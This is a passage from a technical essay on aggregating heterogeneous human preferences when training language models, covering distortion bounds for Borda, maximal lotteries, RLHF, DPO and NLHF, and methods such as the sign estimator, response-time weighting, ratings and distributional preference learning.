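At β = 5, Borda always achieves at least about a fifth of the best average utility, and maximal lotteries achieve at least two fifths. These numbers don't depend on the number of options. As β approaches infinity, the noise and the guarantee both disappear.

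Noise also changes how Borda compares with other rules. The Copeland rule, which counts majority victories, has the same upper bound as Borda and a similar lower bound for large β, so it has no clear advantage in the worst case. Plurality now does much worse than both. Suppose there are 100 options, 2% of people value one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, and the other 98% value that option at 0 and the rest at 1. The 98% split their first places among the 99 options they value. At β = 5, the minority's option gets about 1.2% of first places and each of the others gets about 1%, so plurality picks the minority's option, which has an average utility of 0.02. Borda picks one of the others, each of which has an average utility of 0.98.

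Maximal lotteries benefit from randomising. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses only win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 for large β. Choosing a winner at random is odd in an election, but a language model already draws its responses at random.

### Reading a worst-case ratio

A distortion of 5 means that Borda can lose up to four fifths of the average utility, but developers shouldn't necessarily expect a loss that large. In the three-option profile, b overtakes a only when β is above 22 on the 0-to-1 scale. At β = 5, Borda picks a and loses nothing. At β = 30, it loses a factor of 2.1, while the bound is 30. No population can lose more than the bound, and some population comes close to it, but the bound doesn't measure how common such populations are.

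The guarantee also depends on β, which somebody has to estimate. Gölz and colleagues suggest thinking of a person who, 1% of the time, would choose their worst option over their best. This corresponds to β ≈ 4.6, for which maximal lotteries have a distortion of about 2.3 and Borda has a distortion of at most 4.7. The guarantee gets worse as people answer more consistently, because strong and weak preferences then produce more similar win rates. It also assumes that everyone has the same β.

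Alipour and Goyal point out that the framework is awkward because people choose between options by the difference in utility, while distortion measures the ratio. If everyone values x at 0.01 and y at 0.0001, then x has a hundred times the utility of y. But the difference is only about a hundredth of the utility scale, so at β = 5 people choose x only 51% of the time.

Several of the worst cases above are like this. In the example where every pair splits 50:50, the loss is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 97.5% valued every option 0.1 higher, no comparison would change, but the ratio would fall from 2.53 to 1.14. So the ratio depends partly on a zero point that cannot be inferred from the comparisons.

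However, large ratios can also involve large losses. Suppose 41% of people value y at 1 and x at 0, while 59% value x at 0.35 and y at 0. At β = 5, x wins 50.5% of comparisons, so Borda, majority rule and maximal lotteries all choose x. Average utility is then 0.21, compared with 0.41 under y, a loss of a fifth of the whole scale.

### Staying near the reference policy

All these guarantees concern the option a method ranks first. A language model may be unable to give that option much probability, because training keeps its policy near the reference policy. The order of the other options then matters, and Borda's guarantee doesn't cover it.

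Gölz and colleagues limit the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy and compare the trained policy with the best policy within that limit, so a method is not penalized for failing to reach a response that the limit rules out. They prove that under these conditions, the distortion of both RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β.

The following example is adapted from their proof, again with β = 5:

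| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average utility** | 0.194 | 0.03 | **0.97** |
| Win rate against c | 3.2% | 3.6% | 50% |

Suppose that 99% of the options drawn for comparison are c, and the rest are divided equally between a and b. The 97% like a more than b, but they like c so much more than either that they pick a over c only 1.8% of the time and b over c 0.7% of the time. The 3% pick a over c 50% of the time and b over c 99% of the time. This large difference in a few people's choices outweighs the small difference in everyone else's, so b has a higher Borda score than a and gets a higher reward. In a direct comparison, 71% would choose a over b, but such comparisons are too rare to change this ordering.

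This does no harm if the policy can move to c, which is the best option and has the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b half the time each and almost never produces c. A divergence limit of $\ln 2$ lets the policy put nearly all its probability on either a or b, but doesn't let it make c common. The best policy within the limit almost always produces a, with an average utility of about 0.19. RLHF almost always produces b, with an average utility of about 0.03, and loses a factor of 6.5. This is already more than Borda's maximum loss of 5.07 without the limit.

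The loss grows quickly with β. Gölz and colleagues make the minority smaller as β rises and set the majority's utility for a to 1/β. The ratio between a and b is then about 220 at β = 10 and about 22,000 at β = 15. Without the limit, Borda loses at most a factor of 10 or 15 at these values of β.

The example needs extreme conditions. For the policy to put 99% of its probability on b without moving to c, the reference policy must give c a probability of less than about $10^{-138}$. A single long response can be that improbable, but c has to represent every response that people would like equally well. The labelers also spend nearly all their time on an option that the model almost never produces. Developers avoid this mismatch if they sample both responses from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is in that case, and know only that it can still be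 about β. The result is more relevant to developers who reuse comparisons from other, stronger models.

The loss can be even greater when the two options in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit at any β, even when answers are very noisy. They consider this a concern for LM Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

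**Nash learning from human feedback** (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids these failures in theory. It uses the same game as maximal lotteries, but both players must choose policies near the reference policy. In the example, the relevant contest is between a and b, and a wins it with 71%, so the policy moves towards a. How often labelers saw c makes no difference, because the game uses each pair's win rate, not how often the pair appeared.

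The proof is nearly the same as before. The opponent could choose the best policy within the limit, so the NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against that policy. Applying the straight-line inequality once then gives a distortion of at most $K$, for every reference policy, every limit and every way of choosing pairs. The argument also works for other measures of distance, as long as any mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

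If NLHF uses the usual penalty for divergence instead of a limit, the guarantee holds only relative to policies that are no further from the reference policy than the one NLHF produced. The guarantee also assumes accurate win rates, so developers still need enough comparisons between responses the policy might produce.

### Trained models and real preferences

These results describe the worst population for a method. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine what a trained model does for each person in a given population. As in the linear setting of Ge and colleagues, each person's utility and the model's score are both weighted sums of a response's features. The model chooses between two responses with probabilities given by the logistic function of the difference in their scores. A person's welfare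 is the utility they gain over a coin toss between the two.

If the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, it has the same effect on each person's average welfare as a much simpler procedure, which picks a random labeler for each query and does what that labeler would choose. This is because the model's predictions match the labels in total, the same condition that produces the Borda ordering, and under the linear assumption only the totals affect average welfare.

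For example, suppose that all three pairs in the three-option profile are queried equally often and the labels have no noise.

| How the choice is made | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always the option with the higher average utility | 4.93 |
| A random labeler's choice | 3.95 |
| The fitted model, at random | 3.95 |
| Always the option with the higher fitted reward | 3.87 |
| A coin toss | 3.60 |

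The fitted model chooses a over b too rarely and a over c too often, and the two errors cancel. It achieves 80% of the best average utility, but only 26% of the possible gain over a coin toss. This difference shows why ratios from this framework cannot be compared with those of Gölz and colleagues, who measure utility from zero. Always choosing the option with the higher fitted reward makes the result slightly worse in this profile, because the model then always picks b over a.

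Copying a random labeler has no worst-case guarantee. In an earlier example, 90% of people prefer x to y by 1 unit and 10% prefer y to x by 10 units. Always choosing y gives an average of 0.05 units more than a coin toss, while copying a random labeler chooses x 90% of the time and gives 0.04 units less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any such lottery over people, some set of preferences makes the lottery's share of the best possible gain as small as we like. This again happens because a small group has strong preferences and a large majority has weak ones.

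They then looked for this pattern in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems, and responses from language models. They estimated each participant's utilities from that person's choices and calculated the welfare that different methods would produce. In all four datasets, copying a random participant lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger on average. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they held their preferences, not in which option they preferred.

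The language model data come from 2,387 annotators, who disagreed more about which response was better. When choices were nearly noise-free, ordinary preference training left some of these annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Some were also worse off than with a coin toss when the model maximised average utility, so this result doesn't show that training missed the utilitarian choice.

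These findings agree with the small losses that Boutilier and colleagues measured on joke ratings, and both suggest that real populations can be far from the worst case. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a lottery over people, not the Borda rule, and they summarised each language model response with only 15 features, which may leave out what matters most to a minority. They also inferred the strength of preferences from how consistently people chose, which depends partly on how careful they were. In the kidney and trolley data, people chose what should happen to others, so their choices show little about what they stood to lose themselves.

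## What information would recover the average-utility ordering

Pairwise comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility, however many people answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options. Option a is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, option b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average utility is 1. In another population, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average utility is −1. If everyone chooses the option they prefer, b wins half the comparisons in both populations. A deterministic method that uses only these comparisons produces the same ordering for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

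Noise would separate these two populations. At β = 1, b wins 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second. But Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to every continuous relationship between utility differences and choice probabilities. For example, at β = 1, the following two populations give the same data:

- **Population P.** A third of people prefer b to a by 3.23 units, and two thirds prefer a to b by 1 unit. On average, b is 0.41 units better.
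- **Population Q.** A third of people prefer a to b by 3.23 units, and two thirds prefer b to a by 1 unit. On average, b is 0.41 units worse.

In both populations, b wins exactly half of the comparisons, because two people with weak preferences cancel out one person with a strong preference.

These results apply to anonymous data, which doesn't show whether two answers came from the same person. To recover the average-utility ordering, a developer has to either make an assumption about how people disagree or collect another kind of data.

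### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) keep the anonymous comparisons but add the assumption that people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, so that every pattern of deviations is as common as its opposite. This is true if utilities are jointly normally distributed across people, a standard assumption in economic models of choice.

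Under this assumption, a majority always prefers the option with the higher average utility. If two options have the same average, then for each person who prefers x by some amount, another prefers y by the same amount, so x's pooled share is 50%. Raising the average utility of x makes everyone more likely to choose it, so its share rises above 50%.

Aouad and colleagues state the condition for each option separately, but their proof also needs the difference between two options' deviations to be symmetric. Suppose three equally large groups have deviations of −1, 0 and 1 for x, and 0, 1 and −1 for y. Each option's deviations are symmetric, but the difference between them favours y by 1 unit in two groups and x by 2 units in the third. If x is slightly better on average, most people still prefer y.

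The sign estimator fits rewards that agree with as many answers as possible. Let $Y$ be 1 if the labeler chose $x$ and 0 if they chose $y$. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}(r(x)-r(y))\big].$$

This loss depends only on the order of the two rewards, not on the gap between them. If the reward model can give any response any score and all pairs are equally common, minimising the loss is the same as using Kemeny's rule.

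The table applies the method to examples from earlier sections.

| Example | Highest average utility | Borda winner | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-option profile, no noise | a | b | a |
| Two near-copies y and y′, normal deviations | x | y | x |
| $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, uniform comparisons, β = 1 | $y_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
| Pell Grant, two responses, β = 1 | grant information | other content | other content |
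| Summary lengths, β = 1 | short and long | medium | medium |

The method succeeds in the second and third rows because disagreement is symmetric. In the third row, it is symmetric because the two types are equally common and their deviations are always opposite. Disagreement in the three-option profile isn't symmetric, but the majority happens to agree with average utility on every pair. Unlike the Borda ordering, this result doesn't depend on how often labelers see $y_3$.

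The last two rows show where the method fails. In the Pell Grant example, a fifth of students gain 10 units and the rest lose 1, so disagreement is heavily skewed. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, in which 70% of people value an option at 1, the other 30% value it at a large negative number, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. Standard reward learning chooses the harmful option, but so does the sign estimator, because with only two options it follows the same majority.

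The symmetry assumption rules out situations where a small minority has far more at stake than everyone else, which is where the case for using average utility is strongest. A cycle in majority preferences would show that the assumption is false, because majority preferences that follow average utility cannot form a cycle, but neither of the last two rows contains one.

Aouad and colleagues also give a new description of what standard reward learning does. Suppose that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that each person has their own weights, and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. Let $p$ be the probability that a person chooses the first response in a pair. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to their average value of $p(1-p)$ across pairs. The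 value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when a person is equally likely to choose either response, and about 0.05 when they choose one of them 95% of the time. With normally distributed differences, the average falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's preferences, so the influence of people with very strong preferences levels off, much as it does under the Borda rule. Aouad and colleagues conclude instead that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit.

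To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, using summaries of real survey interviews with about 500 questions each. The model gave each persona's probability of preferring one response to another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each persona and treated the average as the truth. With 200,000 training comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 63° for standard reward learning and 41° for the sign estimator. Standard reward learning ordered about 13% of pairs wrongly, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator. A method that sorted users into two groups did better than standard reward learning but worse than the sign estimator.

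The personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some departure from it. But the disagreements were mild, with probabilities differing by about 10 percentage points for a typical pair of personas. When Aouad and colleagues scaled up every deviation to test larger disagreements, the advantage of the sign estimator grew. But scaling doesn't change the shape of the disagreement, so it would not create an intense minority.

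The version of *The Sign Estimator* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds tests on real human-feedback datasets and reports more accurate predictions of preferences than the standard method. These results are useful evidence that the loss works in practice, but they don't show that it recovers average utility, which nobody can observe in those datasets.

This approach has two technical drawbacks. In the linear setting, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The loss also changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign function with a smooth curve and make it steeper during training. They cannot use the logistic loss, the usual smooth substitute, because that would reduce the method to standard reward learning.

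### Linking answers from the same person

Shirali and colleagues instead ask for a little information about labelers. Let $d_i$ be person $i$'s utility difference between two responses, and $\bar d$ the average difference. They approximate the pooled choice probability by

$$\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(d_i)] \approx \sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d_i).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, which treats everyone as having the average preference. The second term corrects for disagreement, but computing it requires the variance of $d_i$. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical learning methods, can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous comparisons.

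Two answers from each person are enough to estimate the average-utility ordering approximately, even if the answers are about different prompts. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model to predict how likely one person is to give both of two specified answers, then apply it to the same pair of responses twice. If people choose each response equally often because everyone is indifferent, a person would choose the first response both times with probability 25%. If the even split instead comes from people being firmly divided, the probability is close to 50%. The excess over 25% therefore measures how much people disagree.

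In the artificial task with responses arranged in a circle, the corrected version of DPO favoured the responses with the highest average utility, unlike ordinary DPO. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy even closer to the utilitarian one, which suggests that the approximation leaves out a lot.

The correction doesn't account for skew. Pooling shrinks the apparent utility gap between two responses when people disagree, and the correction widens it again. In the Pell Grant example at β = 1, the grant information is 1.2 units better on average, but ordinary fitting puts it 0.34 units behind. With the exact variance in the choice probabilities, the nearest solution of the corrected equation puts it 0.55 units behind. The correction makes the estimate worse because it treats the disagreement as symmetric.

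Two answers per person also cannot distinguish populations P and Q:

| | Population P | Population Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses b once | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses b twice out of two | 36% | 36% |
| Chooses b three times out of three | 31% | 26% |

Three answers from the same person to the same question do distinguish them, because the third gives information about skew. This works only if the person's errors are independent each time. In practice, people may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, which would make weak preferences look strong.

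**Answers from every type.** Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which someone from each type of user labels every pair. A loss that uses only the unanimous cases then recovers the utilitarian policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses x instead of y are the product of the types' individual odds. Multiplying odds adds up utility differences, so

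$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } x)}{P(\text{all choose } y)} = e^{\sum_t (u_t(x)-u_t(y))}.$$

In the summary example at β = 1, type A prefers a long summary to a medium one by 3 units, and types B and C each prefer medium by 1 unit. All three choose long 6.9% of the time and medium 2.5% of the time. When all three agree, they choose long 73% of the time, which matches its higher average utility. In the pooled answers, medium wins with 50.3%.

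But this method discards more than 90% of the data. It takes about eleven rounds, or 32 answers, to get one unanimous result. With ten types and every choice close to 50:50, only about 0.2% of rounds would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, if there are more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the trained policy and the reference policy must ignore every case of disagreement to find the utilitarian policy with unlimited data. Developers who train a policy directly on preferences therefore have to choose between a method that reaches the right answer with enough data (consistency) and one that uses their data efficiently.

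They can avoid this choice by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards and using the average to relabel the comparisons. This is consistent and efficient if the types are known, but it requires more training and storage. When each person gives few answers, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests learning a set of features that everyone shares and estimating only each person's weights on them. It also proposes grouping similar people. Both approaches still require putting different people's rewards on a common scale before averaging.

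Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-case loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on data from three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Compared with the standard method, the loss raised agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains are modest given the number of labels required. The standard method used one answer per pair, whereas the unanimous-case method sampled answers from all three types repeatedly until the types agreed.

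### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate average utility from anonymous answers, with only one answer per person (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*).

They assume the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists widely use to describe choices between two options. A person's evidence moves randomly up and down, with a steady drift $v$ equal to the utility of x minus the utility of y. The person chooses x when the evidence reaches an upper boundary $b$, and y when it reaches $-b$. A larger utility difference makes the choice faster and more consistent. If we ignore how long the choice takes, the probability of choosing x is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness $2b$.

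In population P, the people who strongly prefer b would take 38% less time on average than those who slightly prefer a. In population Q, the people who strongly prefer a would be faster. So data that include response times would differ between the two populations.

To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and take the mean. They derive the only smooth weight for which the expected result equals $v$ for every possible $v$. Because this holds for each person, the mean over people equals the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of preferences. The table gives some weights for $b = 1$, with time measured in units of an indifferent person's average response time.

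| Response time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

The boundary is usually unknown, but it can be estimated from the fastest answers, because how often people answer extremely quickly depends mainly on how far the evidence must move to reach it. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true average as the number of answers grows, even when they estimate the boundary from the same data. With many options, they assume that utility is a weighted sum of features and estimate the average weights by ordinary regression. In the limit, this method has a distortion of 1, so it avoids the loss that even maximal lotteries cannot escape with one choice per person.

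In simulations, the error of a Bradley-Terry fit eventually stopped falling, while the error of the response-time estimator continued to fall. Another test used data from an existing experiment in which 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the preferences fitted separately to each participant. With 5,000 anonymous answers, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. Both estimates were good, since the corresponding angles were only about 4° and 6° to 7°. However, the choices were described by only two features, the difference in payment and the delay, which makes this task much simpler than comparing two AI responses.

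Reading time is a bigger problem for language models, because a labeler may spend a minute reading two long answers and a second deciding between them. The paper's appendix discusses how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but the adjustment has to be accurate because the weight rises steeply for short times. For the same reason, an accidental click would count as an extremely strong preference.

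The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. An impulsive person waits for less evidence than a cautious one, so the impulsive person's preferences would look stronger than they are. This is the same problem of comparing utility between people, but with decision speed instead of consistency as the measure. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. They note that standard preference datasets do not yet include response times, although these would take almost no effort to record.

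### Ratings and probabilities

A more direct approach is to ask people how good each response is. If we assume for now that they report their true utilities, we can fit a single score $r(x)$ by minimising the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}_i[(r(x)-u_i(x))^2]$. The derivative with respect to $r(x)$ is $2(r(x) - \mathbb{E}_i[u_i(x)])$, so the error is smallest when $r(x)$ equals average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this result with preference learning. For the three-option profile, regression gives scores of 6, 2.8 and 2 without any information about who rated what. How often each option appears doesn't matter either, as long as the people who rate it are a random sample.

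Real ratings may not be on a common scale. Some people might add 2 to every rating, but this can change the ordering only if they rate some responses more often than others. Differences in how much of the scale people use are harder to deal with. In the three-option profile, if the 60% who like a best shrank all their ratings to less than 24% of their true utilities, b would have the highest average.

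A scale with few points also limits how strong a preference anyone can report. In the Pell Grant example, the minority must be able to report a gain more than four times as large as the majority's loss for the average to be above neutral. On a five-point scale with 3 as neutral, suppose the majority rates the grant information 2 and the minority rates it 5. The average is then 2.6, below neutral, even though including the information gives higher average utility. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range would correct for differences in how people use the scale, but it has the same drawback as relative utilitarianism.

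A more basic doubt is whether the answers measure anything stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that labelers often respond without a genuine opinion, form preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or interpret the same question differently. They think this problem should be solved before deciding how to aggregate. It affects comparisons too, but differences in interpretation are especially damaging for ratings, because a rating of 7 has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone.

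Park and colleagues suggest asking each labeler to divide 100% between the answers according to how much they like them. If the percentages match the choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of their ratio is the utility difference. In population P, a third of people would give b 96% and two thirds would give it 27%. The plain average is 50%, but the average log-odds are 0.41, which is the correct average utility difference at β = 1. So one honest response from each person would be enough. But the result is very sensitive near the ends of the scale, because moving from 96% to 99% adds about 1.4 units, while moving from 50% to 53% adds about 0.1.

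### Estimating a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect disagreement that the data do not explain. A DPL model gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, and the probability that a labeler prefers $x$ to $y$ is

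$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{s(x)^2+s(y)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version uses ten evenly spaced utility levels and estimates the probability of each. Developers fit either version to ordinary comparisons, so DPL requires no new data.

In the three-option profile, the model can match the observed shares of 60%, 60% and 90% as closely as we like by making option a's spread very large and its mean higher than option b's. It therefore correctly ranks a first and identifies it as the option people disagree about most.

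But the impossibility result still applies to DPL. If the majority valued a at 3.5 instead of 10, b would have the higher average utility, but the comparisons would be the same and DPL would still rank a first. The normal version also assumes that each response's utilities are symmetric around the mean, so a response with a higher mean always wins a majority. Like the sign estimator, it would get the Pell Grant example wrong.

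In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on their partly relabelled mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured explained variance, the share of variation in utility that comes from differences between responses' means rather than from the spread within responses. With the normal version, explained variance was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. The drop correctly indicated that the combined labels followed different criteria. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of labels, so the measure is better for comparing datasets than for judging one by itself.

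They also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. When they ranked responses by the mean of the estimated distribution, the two DPL models preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, worse than the ordinary model's 25.1%. Ranking by the first percentile instead lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% in both cases, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

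This is a good way to avoid responses that some labelers strongly reject, but that is a different aim from maximising average utility. A response that most people find very useful and a few find slightly annoying could score badly because people's opinions of it vary. The evidence is also old and limited. The experiment used a small 2023 model, and the data was relabelled by GPT-3.5, which agreed with the original human labels only 63% of the time when it judged by the same criterion.

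### Incentives to misreport

If a method gives more weight to strong preferences, people have a reason to make their preferences look strong. Under the Borda rule, they can do this by burying a serious rival, which means ranking it below options they like less, as a's supporters did to b in the leaderboard example. But burying requires a third option, and it can backfire if too many people do it and the option they pretended to like wins.

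Exaggerating is easier under averaged ratings than under the Borda rule because it works even when there are only two options. Suppose ten people rate x and y from 0 to 10. Nine rate x one point above y, and the tenth rates y one point above x, so x leads by eight points in total. If the tenth person instead gives x a 0 and y a 10, y wins by one point. If the other nine then exaggerate as well, x wins by 80 points. The ratings now amount to a majority vote and no longer show how strongly each person prefers an option, which was the reason for collecting them.

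Other sources of information about intensity have the same weakness. People who know that the developer treats quick or consistent answers as signs of strong preference can exaggerate by answering that way. The sign estimator doesn't reward exaggeration on a single pair, because it counts each answer once. With three or more options, however, people can still sometimes gain by misreporting how they rank the others.

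One remedy from auction theory is to charge people for the loss their reports cause everyone else. In the ten-person example, if the tenth person exaggerates and changes the result from x to y, the other nine lose one unit each, so the charge is nine units. The tenth person gains only one unit and would do better to be honest. Someone who truly preferred y by ten units would be willing to pay nine, and y would then have the higher total utility.

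Park and colleagues apply mechanism design of this kind to labelers who report percentages. In their model, a labeler wants the combined opinion to be close to their own and also cares about the cost they pay. Park and colleagues set the costs so that honest reporting is the best strategy, and their aggregation rule maximises total welfare in that model.

However, payments would be hard to use for average utility. If the charge is in money, a well-off student can pay more to express a mild preference than a low-income student can afford, so the Pell Grant problem could return in a different form. The mechanism also assumes that labelers care how the model turns out, but most paid labelers have little reason to.

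It may be more practical to limit manipulation than to eliminate it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes a training method that must satisfy the Pareto principle, give groups influence in proportion to their size, and meet an axiom called population-bounded manipulability. The method limits what a small group can achieve by misreporting, but it also limits a small group that honestly reports a great need, so a developer who adopts it gives up part of what average utility was meant to achieve.
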